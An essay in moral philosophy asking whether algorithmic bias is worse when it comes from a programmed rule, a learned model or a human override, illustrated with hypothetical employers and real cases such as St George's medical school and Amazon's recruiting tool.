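# Does it matter morally whether a bias was programmed, learned by a model or added by a human?

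## Three origins of a biased decision, and what is being judged

Algorithmic bias usually refers to unfair patterns in decisions that computers make or help to make, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. The unfairness can arise in three ways. A person can write it into the program as a rule. A machine-learning model can pick it up from the past examples it uses to work out its own way of scoring people. Or a person can change the program's fair output and make it unfair. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these differences matter morally when the people affected fare exactly the same.

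An example, the three employers, holds the effect constant. Each employer has 100 men and 100 women applying, equally qualified, and each interviews 50 of the men and 30 of the women. They get there by different routes:

- The first employer's program contains a written rule that deducts points from women.
- The second employer uses a model that learned from the firm's past choices. The model never receives an applicant's sex, but it marks down features of a CV that are common among women.
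- The third employer has a neutral ranking, which yields 40 men and 40 women. A manager then swaps ten of the women for ten men.

The origin of a bias is the step at which it enters the decision. In the example, that step is a programmed rule (an instruction that a person wrote and the computer applies as written), a learned model, or a human override (a person's change to the output in a particular case). An even-handed employer with 80 interviews to give would interview about 40 men and 40 women, so in each firm about ten women lose an interview to ten men. Where the manager made the swaps, those ten women can be identified. Where there is a written rule, somebody can identify them by deleting the deduction and running the program again. The learned model has no single line to delete, and a model built in another way might well pick a different forty women.

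### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, "bias" is a technical term that does not by itself imply unfairness. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs too high on the notice board. Tall people sign up more often, which is selection bias. If the average height is 210 cm in the sample but 170 cm in the population, the 40 cm difference is the estimator bias. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, add inductive bias, which is also morally neutral in itself. It consists of the assumptions about the shape of the answer that any method needs in order to learn. For example, a method that can only fit straight lines will get a curve wrong however much data it has.

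Bias in the moral sense requires a standard that the decision ought to meet. In both senses, bias can be defined as a systematic departure from such a standard, and the kind that raises a moral question disadvantages a group without justification. Most people mean this kind when they use the word "bias" on its own.

A skew that is harmless in one task can be a moral bias in another. Stinson's example is alphabetical order, which Toronto-area school boards used in 2020 to sort online pupils into virtual classes. The boards then fell behind in hiring teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. The pupils whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also once supervised an exam hall where alphabetical order had produced much the same racial sorting, but the desks and lighting were as good as in the other halls, so nobody was disadvantaged.

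The choice of standard matters a good deal. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* distinguishes two senses of bias. An algorithm is biased in the descriptive sense if its predictions are more accurate for one class of people than for another, and in the normative sense if that difference also makes it wrong to use the algorithm for everyone. Equal accuracy doesn't settle the moral question. The second employer's model could pass the descriptive test by predicting the old selectors' decisions as accurately for women as for men, but it would still repeat their preference for men and so fail when judged against the applicants' qualifications.

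People can also disagree about the standard itself. The same paper describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on all of these because of past discrimination. Some would say the algorithm is simply accurate, while others would call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse. This disagreement doesn't arise in the case of the three employers, because the example stipulates that the women are as well qualified as the men.

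### How a model learns a pattern nobody wrote

Building a predictive model starts with past cases whose outcomes are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the examples of employees who did well and borrowers who repaid. The second employer has old CVs, each marked with whether the selectors invited the applicant. In a simple version, the learning algorithm gives each feature of a CV a weight, compares the resulting scores with the selectors' decisions, adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until further adjustment no longer helps.

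Suppose the old pile matches the example, with 50 invitations for 100 men and 30 for 100 equally qualified women. Twenty of the women and none of the men mention netball. These twenty were as qualified as everyone else and were invited at the same rate as other women, so six of them got an invitation. The invitation rate for CVs with "netball" is then 30 per cent (6 of 20), against 41 per cent (74 of 180) for the rest. Qualifications are the same in both groups and cannot explain the gap, so giving "netball" a negative weight reduces the mismatch with the old decisions. One such word changes few decisions, but a few dozen together may separate women from men nearly as well as a box marked "sex" would.

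Nobody wrote a rule against women, and the algorithm did not malfunction. Bridewell and colleagues explain that learning algorithms are designed to capture the statistics of their training data in a model, so when social prejudice has shaped the only available data, the most accurate model risks perpetuating that prejudice.

In a well-known real case, reported by Dastin (2018) in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Amazon's models learned from ten years of mostly male CVs and marked down any that contained the word "women's", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed those penalties but could not be sure that others would not appear, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

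### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, is still the usual starting point for classifying such cases, and it distinguishes three sources of bias. Preexisting bias lies in society or in the people who design a system, whether or not they are aware of it, and usually predates the system. Technical bias comes from the tools and the design, for instance a screen too small to show all the options, or a formula that captures a vague concept badly. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because they differ from the users the designers had in mind, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

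This classification does not correspond to the three employers, because the same type of bias can get into a decision by any of the three routes. A firm's old preference for men is preexisting bias whether somebody writes it down as a deduction, a model extracts it from the files, or a manager acts on it. The categories also overlap. Stinson applies them to Street Bump, a smartphone app that reported bumps in the road to the system that allocated repairs. Richer districts have more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. The cause could be a preexisting inequality, a technology that only some phones have, or a mismatch between the real users and the expected ones, and Stinson finds it hard to say which.

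She proposes separating the question of where in the system the bias sits from the question of who, if anyone, is morally or legally responsible for it. Data can be skewed even if the people who collected it were careful, and a model can be unfair even if its programmers meant well. In the example of the three employers, we can change one answer without changing the other. Whoever wrote the rule may have copied the deduction from an older form without reading it, and the firm with the model may have chosen its training data knowing that the model's decisions would be biased. So the origin of a bias is evidence about blame, and sometimes good evidence, but it does not settle who is responsible.

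Even finding where a bias entered can be hard. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in 2020 that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Stinson replies that bias can enter at any stage, from the choice of problem to the use of the result, and cites the grades that British pupils received that summer after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' predictions to fit each school's past results, so a pupil at a school that had never had an A* could not get one, whatever her own record. Stinson attributes the fault to how the model was built, since the historical data was complete.

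The system also had a second fault with a different origin. Ofqual had decided not to adjust grades at all in classes of fewer than five. London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* (2020) points out that such classes are much more common in private schools, whose results were therefore less likely to go down. The same grades were thus affected by a pattern in the historical record and an exception written into the rules, and both worked against pupils at state schools.

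### What a moral judgment can be about

Someone judging the three employers may be judging any of four things. The first is the outcome, in which 50 men and 30 women got an interview. The second is the decision or policy, which was to deduct the points, rely on the model or make the swaps. The third is the people involved, including the manager, whoever wrote the rule, whoever bought the model and whoever should have checked it. The fourth is what the employer owes afterwards, which might be an interview for the women who missed one, a repair to the system, or an apology.

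Much of the disagreement about origins comes from people judging different things. Someone who says the three employers are on a par is probably looking at the interview lists, while someone who says the third is the worst is probably thinking of the manager. Both may be right. A real disagreement remains about whether the decision or policy of deducting points from women is wrong in some way beyond the interviews they lose.

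The word "biased" makes it easy to confuse a remark about an outcome with a claim about what somebody owes. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased in the public settings where people usually do so already means demanding that someone fix it, compensate its victims or stop using it indiscriminately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar confusion to scholars who do not make clear what they take fairness to require. It also notes that some writers assess the score an algorithm produces, while others insist on assessing the score together with its likely use.

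The four judgments can also differ within a single case. The second firm may owe some women an interview even if nobody there deserves much blame. If a manager enters his ten swaps and the software fails to save them, he has harmed no one, but most people would still think badly of him.

### The admissions program at St George's

The origins are seldom as separate in real cases as they are in the example. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and an admissions assessor there, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. About three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote rules to mimic them. By 1979 the program's gradings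 matched the selection panel's 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial selection.

Late in 1986 two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, summarises the findings. Women and members of racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record, and as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of sex or race. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

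High scores were bad, and applicants had 15 points added for a non-European name and three on average for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant in two ways. The applicant scored 19 as a Caucasian man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-Caucasian woman, which would have led to a rejection. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum reported.

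This was a programmed rule, like the first employer's. But Franglen had derived it from the panel's past choices and adjusted it until it matched them, which is roughly what a learning algorithm does automatically. The preference itself came from the human selectors. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. That is probably mostly true, but the agreement figure cannot prove it. The program differed from the panel in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, and the sixty applicants were only 3 per cent of the 2,000, so it could have been harsher on them than the panel would have been, or kinder.

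The case also shows how much the choice of outcome matters. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at neighbouring Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better by that measure. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that the count was misleading because 37 per cent of the non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round that fills empty places after the exam results, compared with 11 per cent of the Caucasians. Many non-Caucasian students had therefore got in without being screened by the program.

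Accounts conflict about who knew what. The school said it had no idea that race was in the program, and that nobody had raised the point during its review. Collier writes that a junior administrator, William Evans, did raise it in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep it confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who reviewed the program noticed that it weighed name and place of birth, and Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal. The Commission criticised both the many staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew and did not report it.

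It chose not to serve the school with a formal non-discrimination notice. St George's tried to trace the people it might have wronged and offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected. The program had been used for four years and had denied interviews to up to 60 applicants a year, or as many as 240 in total.

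## Harm: the argument that the origin makes no difference

Each of the three employers costs about ten women an interview. If that loss is what makes their decisions wrong, there is a short argument that the origin of the bias is beside the point:

1. A biased decision is wrong because, and to the degree that, it leaves people worse off without justification.
2. The origin of the bias does not change who loses what.
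3. So the origin does not change how wrong the decision is.

Harm-based accounts of discrimination rest on something like the first premise. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already, and undeservedly, badly off. He also counts harm cumulatively, so that many small acts of discrimination add up to a group's disadvantage.

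In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies the idea to systems that never use group membership but do use features correlated with it. He argues that their unequal effects are bad when and because they cause harm. This is weaker than the premise above, because he leaves open whether anything else could make them bad. But in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, he also argues that an employer's bad motives plausibly count against the employer's character and not against the act. That would remove one obvious way for the origin to matter.

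In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, which focuses on race in the United States, Kassam and Marino (2022) defend what they call a social impact approach. On their view, the use of an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to the existing racial hierarchy, whether or not anyone intended it.

These accounts lead to different conclusions if we reverse the example, so that 50 women and 30 men get interviews. For Thomsen, ten men have lost something, and how bad that is depends on how much missing an interview harms them. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, their loss matters less if men are better off to begin with. Under Kassam and Marino's test, if we extend it from race to sex, the reversed case would not be discrimination at all.

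They also differ over accurate predictions. Kassam and Marino hold that even a model whose predictions are all correct can be discriminatory if its use perpetuates racial inequality. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, is less ready to condemn unequal effects. He argues that a group's disadvantage in one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just, and that group averages don't show what happens to the individuals in the group. None of these accounts treats the origin of a bias as morally important in itself.

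### Ten interviews moved, none lost

The example of the three employers already raises a problem for the first premise. Each firm holds 80 interviews whether or not it is biased, so the bias changes who misses out but not how many people do, and it is unclear what extra harm it causes.

Thomsen calls this the Musical chairs objection and illustrates it with a university that admits the 100 applicants its system ranks highest. He replies that the same rejection does not hurt everyone equally. Members of groups that have been discriminated against in the past are often more vulnerable, partly because they tend to be poorer. Suppose a missed interview lowers a woman's wellbeing by 12 units and a man's by 10. Moving ten interviews from women to men then harms the women by 120 units and spares the men 100, for a net harm of 20. Thomsen also counts the harms that spread through a whole group once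 people learn of the unequal treatment, such as humiliation, stereotyping and loss of trust.

In this form the reply saves the premise, but the net harm is 20 rather than the 120 that most people would have in mind, and it falls to zero if women are no more vulnerable than men and nobody finds out. A defender could instead rely on the words "without justification" and argue that each of the ten women has a complaint because there was no good reason to prefer a man who was no better qualified. That seems closer to what people object to. But the complaint then depends largely on the lack of a good reason, and a critic can ask whether the employer's real reason matters too.

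### How origins change what people lose

The second premise is true of the three employers only because the example assumes that the same number of women lose interviews at each. If a vendor sold the learned model to 300 employers, each with the same number of applicants as before, women would lose 3,000 interviews to the model in a single round of hiring, compared with ten lost to the manager's swaps.

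A bias in a rule or a model may also last longer than a manager's habit, which ends when he leaves or somebody stops him, because the rule or model runs until somebody changes it. A model can also help to produce evidence that seems to confirm its predictions. Kassam and Marino cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of a program that wrongly scores a defendant as likely to reoffend. The court gives him a harsher sentence, prison leads to more trouble with the law, and the score ends up looking right.

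It is less clear which origin makes a bias easiest to detect. Anyone with access can read a written rule, although many of the staff at St George's did not know what theirs contained. A learned model is harder to read, but an auditor can give it the same CV twice with one detail changed, which is difficult to do with a manager. Secrecy adds to the harm by letting the bias last longer, but reduces it by sparing the group the humiliation of knowing about it.

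A decision is probably hardest to contest when a model made it. Kassam and Marino, drawing on the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, explain that to prove a case based on unequal effects, a rejected applicant in the United States must identify the practice responsible, compile statistics showing that it disadvantages a group, and rebut the employer's defence that the business needs it. Showing that an algorithm caused the result is particularly hard, and the employer may be able to cite the model's predictive success as the business need.

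### Rejection by every employer at once

Counting lost interviews doesn't show how they are spread among applicants. Suppose the same 200 people apply to ten employers. In one case, every employer starts with a neutral shortlist that includes the same 40 women, and a manager at each one removes ten of them at random. In the other, all ten use the same model, which drops the same ten women every time.

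| | Ten managers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews that women lose in total | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss for each of the 40 women | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a given one of the 40 loses all ten | about 1 in a million | 1 in 4 |

Women lose the same number of interviews in both cases, but a woman who loses two or three still has seven or eight left, while the shared model leaves ten women with none. If a woman's first interview is worth more to her than her tenth, the shared model does more harm.

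Creel and Hellman (2022) are mainly concerned with this kind of exclusion in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an employer who rejects people on a senseless criterion, such as the colour of their shoelaces, does not wrong them merely by being arbitrary. Arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same system excludes the same people across a whole sector, and the problem is worse the more complete the exclusion is and the more important the good they are denied. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion does not provide. Even the fact that a criterion serves each employer's interests may not be enough to justify it.

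The harm can occur without bias against any group. If all ten employers used the same neutral ranking, they would all reject the same 120 of the 200 equally qualified applicants. If each employer drew its 80 names at random instead, only about one of the 200 would be rejected by all ten.

Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener, HireVue. They also doubt that competition between vendors would be enough to prevent repeated rejection, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. They cite an image-recognition contest in which many of the winning systems learned the same quirks from the shared pictures. This evidence makes repeated rejection plausible, but it does not measure how often real employers reject the same applicant.

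Their proposed remedy is to pick at random, for each decision, from several models that perform about equally well. For example, suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer tosses a coin to choose between the two, about half of them wrongly reject Juan and the rest wrongly reject Alice. The number of mistakes stays the same, but they are shared between Juan and Alice.

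### Origin as a predictor of harm

A defender of the argument can accept all this and amend the second premise so that the origin matters, but only through its effect on what people lose. A model that one firm buys and uses for a single round does no more damage than the manager's ten swaps. People can also spread a bias widely without machine learning. Kassam and Marino mention redlining, in which American civic organisations with racist intentions drew neighbourhood boundaries to influence who got a mortgage. Many lenders could apply those boundaries, as many employers can buy one model.

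On this view, knowing a bias's origin helps us estimate the harm, much as knowing a driver's age helps an insurer estimate the cost of claims. That is a good reason for a regulator to inspect a vendor's model before it inspects one manager. Once we know the harm, though, the origin makes no further moral difference, so two biased decisions that do equal harm are equally wrong. This seems to me the version of the argument worth debating.

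Scale also matters to an objection to Lippert-Rasmussen's account, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the harm of discrimination comes from many acts accumulating, one person's contribution may be too small to make any difference, which makes it hard to explain what that person did wrong. The objection has some force in the case of a manager who makes ten swaps, but much less in the case of a vendor whose model moves 3,000 interviews in one round.

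### Earlier wrongs carried forward

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has an idea that challenges even the amended argument. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), she uses the court's reasoning in a 1969 American case to explain why a practice with unequal effects sometimes wrongs people. The court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African-Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs.

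In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) says that a decision-maker compounds an injustice when they act on the fact that someone has suffered it, or on its immediate effects, and thereby make its harm worse. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, and such victims are more likely to die within the year. The price accurately reflects the risk, but Amy now pays more because of what her abuser did. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unjustly underfunded schools never taught her.

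Better data does not necessarily solve the problem. Hellman imagines a lender who stops using salary because racial discrimination has depressed the earnings of applicants like Darnell. The new model uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may well have harmed Darnell in all of these respects too. So the data can be entirely correct about him and still make the effects of past discrimination count against his loan application.

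Hellman argues that compounding an injustice gives the decision-maker a reason not to act that is separate from the harm done, though other reasons can outweigh it. An employer still has good reason to want skilled staff, and Hellman accepts that her principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the others. Good evidence that injustice caused the shortfall is enough to give the employer this reason, even without proof, and the reason is stronger the more likely the injustice is.

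A manager might take a sudden dislike to people from one town, while a model marks down people from unjustly underfunded schools. If each denies ten equally well-off people an interview, Hellman has a reason to object to the model that does not apply to the manager. That reason depends on the history behind the criterion, which began before the bias entered the decision, so it can apply to any of the three origins. An employer can write a rule that demands certain school grades, and a manager can override a ranking because of those grades.

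The learned model in the example of the three employers counts "netball" against an applicant only because the old selectors preferred men. Hellman says that using a feature whose predictive value comes from an earlier injustice may compound that injustice. But Amy suffers twice from a wrong that somebody did to her, whereas a woman who applies today may never have met the old selectors. The model does to her what they did to other women, which looks more like repeating an injustice than compounding one, unless we think of women as a group as the victim.

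Defenders of harm-based accounts could reply to Hellman that Amy is already badly off, so on Lippert-Rasmussen's account a further loss to her counts for more, whatever the reason she is badly off. To test this reply, we can compare two people who are equally badly off, one because of discrimination and the other because of an illness that was nobody's fault. If turning them down is equally bad, extra concern for the badly off is enough to explain Hellman's point. If turning down the victim of discrimination is worse, equal harms can be unequally wrong and the first premise is false.

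Hellman is more confident that there is a reason against compounding injustice, but does not rule out a similar reason against compounding misfortune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, leans towards the view that what matters for indirect discrimination is that a group is among the worst off, whether or not earlier discrimination put it there.

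### Worse than what?

Whether a decision leaves people worse off depends on what we compare it with. Women do worse under the learned model than they would under an even-handed process, but no worse than they did under the old selectors. If the firm's only other option is to bring those selectors back, scrapping the model will not help women.

Thomsen asks what we should compare a system with when deciding whether its discrimination is a reason not to use it. He imagines a court that uses a program to predict which offenders will reoffend. The program discriminates to some extent, but the alternative is judges with strong unconscious racial biases, some of whom are privately racist. If any bad discrimination were a reason to drop the program, the court would have a reason to switch to the more discriminatory judges, which makes no sense.

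It is also not enough for a system to do better than human judges. If a second program is better than the judges but worse than the first, the court has a reason not to switch to it. Thomsen also rejects comparison with the least discriminatory program that anybody could train. That standard would be too lenient where human judges would do better than any program, and too strict where the better program does not exist yet and the court has to use something in the meantime.

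He concludes that using a system is bad, as far as discrimination goes, if its discrimination is worse than that of an available alternative. An alternative is available to users if they can adopt it now, and to developers if they can build it. So the firm may have no discrimination-based reason to abandon the learned model while the old selectors are the only other choice, but it would have one as soon as it could use a neutral ranking. The model's developers may have had a reason to build something better from the start.

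This standard doesn't depend on a harm-based account, because Thomsen leaves open what makes one option more badly discriminatory than another. It does require evidence about the people a system would replace, because the system may not do better than they do. Thomsen cites a study in which COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, predicted no better than untrained people, though he notes that some other programs do better than humans.

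Comparing how many people humans and programs treat unfairly is not enough either, for the reason Creel and Hellman give. A court that replaces twenty biased judges with one program may treat fewer people unfairly overall. But someone who would have fared badly before only three of the judges may now get the same bad score every time.

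## Intention and disrespect: whether there is more to the wrong than the harm

Some decisions seem wrong even though they leave nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job, everybody believes his story that her work was poor, and women as a group lose nothing. If he still wronged her, something other than harm must explain why.

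People who hold harm-based accounts can resist this. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the employer shows bad character, but that this doesn't make the firing impermissible. Others say that losing a job is a harm even when a better one follows. But discrimination always takes something from its victim, so this reply comes close to making discrimination wrong by definition. One could also argue that a general rule against discrimination prevents so much harm that people should follow it even in the rare harmless case. If the woman found out, she would surely complain that the employer held her sex against her, and all these answers seem to leave that out.

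### The discriminator's state of mind

Mental-state accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's intentions, beliefs or attitudes. The legal theorist Larry Alexander defended an early version in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* (1992). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, people discriminate wrongfully when they act on a false belief that someone has less moral worth than others.

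The philosopher Richard Arneson defines wrongful discrimination more broadly. In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006), he says that it occurs when someone treats a person differently than they otherwise would have, because of unwarranted animus or prejudice against people of that type. Animus is hostility or aversion, while prejudice requires only beliefs formed in a culpably bad way. Arneson's example is a man who has nothing against Korean-Americans but lazily absorbs negative beliefs about them from the surrounding culture and acts on those beliefs. He would be prejudiced even if the beliefs happened to be true. How much care he owes depends on the stakes, so he may be more casual about awarding good-conduct badges to Cub Scouts than about allocating scarce medical treatment.

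Arneson imagines running a doughnut shop and announcing that he will hire on a whim. This would irritate applicants, but he doubts that it would violate the rights of the better qualified ones. If he is right, the best applicant has no right to the job, so passing over a good candidate is not enough for wrongful discrimination. On this view, sexist hiring is wrong because of the attitude behind it.

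Arneson accepts an awkward consequence of his account. Suppose custom keeps Black workers in menial jobs, and an employer with no racial hostility or prejudice follows the custom because his customers reward him. Arneson says this employer acts wrongly by helping to sustain other people's discrimination. But if nobody in the society were hostile or prejudiced and everyone kept to the custom because it paid, none of them would be a wrongful discriminator on his account, though he calls the situation heinous and says these people unfairly harm others. A firm whose model carries on the old selectors' preference for men could be in a similar position if nobody now working there thinks badly of women.

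### "No mind, no discrimination"

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, considers an argument that mental-state accounts invite. In outline:

1. A decision is wrongful discrimination only if whoever makes it has an objectionable attitude or belief about the people it disadvantages.
2. A learned model has no attitudes or beliefs.
3. So a learned model's biased decisions are not wrongful discrimination.

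As it stands, the argument is too broad, because it would also clear the employer with the written rule, whose program has no attitudes either. The deduction looks like discrimination because of the person who wrote it, so we should also ask about the people behind the learned model.

Binns mentions developers and decision-makers who build in a bias on purpose, and others who negligently overlook one they never intended. An employer who chooses a model because it shortlists few women has the same attitude as a manager who removes them by hand. Carelessness is harder to fit into Arneson's account. Someone who carelessly absorbs a stereotype ends up with a belief about a group, such as Korean-Americans. A firm that trusts a score just as carelessly may believe only that low-scoring applicants are weak, without having any belief about women. So the firm may be at fault without being prejudiced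 in Arneson's sense.

Another reply is that the prejudice is in the training data. Binns notes that some philosophers hold groups morally responsible for collective judgments, in which an institution combines many individuals' views. A model trained on past decisions also combines many people's judgments, and if those people discriminated deliberately, we might criticise the result on similar grounds. This fits St George's fairly well, since Franglen set out to reproduce the choices of a panel that was still at work. It fits the second employer less well, because the members of a committee know which case they are deciding, while the old selectors were judging other applicants and may have left the firm years ago. They may deserve blame for those earlier rejections, but it would be odd to say that they discriminated against a woman who applied last week. The reply also doesn't help where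 the data records events, such as whether borrowers repaid, rather than people's judgments.

Binns treats these as special cases and thinks that mental-state accounts do not otherwise apply naturally to algorithms. A critic of these accounts can therefore argue that premise 1 is false. If the women the model marks down have the same complaint as the women who lose points under the written rule, then wrongful discrimination does not require an objectionable state of mind.

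Arneson would presumably answer that the two groups of women have different complaints. He holds that unequal effects are not wrong in themselves, but that the law may still forbid conduct that is not immoral. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, families with only mild preferences about their neighbours' race produce sharply segregated districts. If this cuts poor Black children off from contacts that would help them, the state may have good reason to ban racial discrimination in selling and renting homes, even if no family did anything wrong. Someone who holds a mental-state account could support a ban on biased models in the same way. So even if the argument's conclusion is true, it does not follow that the second employer may go on using the model.

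### Bad people and wrong acts

A more general objection to mental-state accounts is that intentions are relevant to judging the person but usually not to whether the act was permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrates this with a case about a doctor, which Hellman (2005) adapts in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*. A patient is in terrible pain. His doctor is jealous of him, wants him dead, and gives him a large dose of a drug because he wrongly believes it will kill him. The dose is safe and relieves the pain well.

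The doctor is a bad man, but giving the drug was the right thing to do. If his intention made the act impermissible, he would have to withhold the drug even though a kinder colleague could give the same patient the same dose, which seems absurd. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons and affects how we should respond to the agent.

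Hellman notes that the doctor's case is not quite like hiring. The patient needs the drug, so there is one right thing to do, but an employer with several good applicants may choose any of them. When several choices are permissible, the reason for choosing one seems to matter more. In Arneson's example, he may decline to share his ice cream cone with his little brother, but perhaps not out of spite. Likewise, he suggests, it may be permissible to hire a white man over a better qualified Hispanic woman, but not because of racial hostility or misogyny.

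Hellman replies with an example from Scanlon. Suppose I break a promise because I profit from it. My greed is a defect in me, but the act is wrong because I promised, and it would be just as wrong if I had broken the promise for some other inadequate reason. Similarly, an employer who prefers white applicants acts wrongly because race affects a decision it should not affect, whether or not he wants it to. Orchestras audition players behind a screen because even a well-meaning director may hear a woman's playing differently when he can see her.

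This reply seems right about unconscious bias, which is hard to excuse merely because nobody intended it. It also means that for the three employers we need to find out only whether sex affected the decisions, not whether anyone meant to disadvantage women. Sex clearly did affect them under the written rule, and also in the manager's swaps if he removed the women because they were women. With the learned model, the answer depends on whether marking down "netball" counts as letting sex affect the decision.

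Scanlon does not go as far as Hellman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats wrongful discrimination as an exception to his general view, so an employer's reasons can make an otherwise permissible dismissal impermissible. Alexander, by contrast, had come to think by 2015 that the general view undermines accounts like the one he gave in 1992.

### Harm aimed at and harm foreseen

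The doctrine of double effect gives intention a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be impermissible. The usual illustration compares two bombers in a just war. One bombs a military facility, knowing that the blast will also destroy a children's hospital next door. The other bombs the same facility because the blast will destroy the hospital, which he hopes will frighten the enemy into surrender. Both bombings kill the same children, but under the doctrine the first may be permissible and the second is not.

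Thomson finds it strange that a pilot should have to examine his own intentions to find out whether he may drop his bombs. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that defenders of the doctrine need not tell him to do this. A pilot who wants to act permissibly will normally work out what he may do before he forms an intention. But if he already intends to kill the children, he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

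The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the children have no right that the pilot act only for good reasons, since his reasons do nothing to them. McMahan answers that many critics of the doctrine think it is worse to kill someone than to let him die, even when the victim will die at the same moment either way. If the difference between killing and letting die can matter without making the victim worse off, perhaps the agent's aim can too. This is a good reply to Kamm, although it will not persuade critics who also deny that killing is worse than letting die. McMahan thought in 2009 that the doctrine had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers.

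American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Hellman cites a 1979 case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. Veterans were overwhelmingly men, so the effect on women was easy to foresee. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it held that a discriminatory purpose requires legislators to choose a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

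To see what the distinction does for hiring, we can add a fourth employer. He uses the same learned model as the second, but an auditor has told him that it costs ten women an interview in each round. He keeps it because it saves his staff two days of reading. The four then look like this:

- Whoever wrote the deduction probably aimed at fewer interviews for women, either for its own sake or as a way of getting more men. If he copied the line from an older form without reading it, he aimed at nothing of the kind.
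- The second employer neither aimed at the women's loss nor foresaw it.
- The manager aimed at it, since removing ten women was his way of making room for ten men.
- The fourth employer foresees the loss but does not aim at it. If somebody repaired the model overnight he would have no objection, whereas the manager would be annoyed to find his swaps undone.

The fourth employer acts wrongly under the doctrine of double effect too. The doctrine permits a foreseen harm only if the good is large enough to justify it and, as McMahan states it, only if the harm is unavoidable. Saving two days of reading probably does not justify ten unfair rejections in every round, and if a neutral ranking is available, the rejections are also avoidable. Still, the manager would have needed a stronger justification for causing the same loss.

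On Thomson's view, if the manager and the fourth employer have the same alternatives, and all other relevant facts are the same, the only difference between them is in what we should think of them. The women therefore have the same objection to both decisions. Many people will feel that this is nearly right but understates what is wrong with the manager's choice. Accounts based on respect are attempts to explain what is missing.

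Intention may also help us identify an employer's rule. Alexander imagines an official who opens the town swimming pool whenever he sees white people coming and closes it when he sees Black people. "Open" and "closed" are both acceptable rules, and Alexander argues that only the official's purpose shows that the real rule is "whites may swim and Blacks may not". An employer could do something similar by using the biased model only in rounds when many women apply. Hellman thinks the argument is circular, because it assumes that the real rule is whatever the official intends. Records of when the official opened and closed the pool would also be strong evidence of the rule. But after only one or two occasions they might show very little, and we would probably want to know what he intended.

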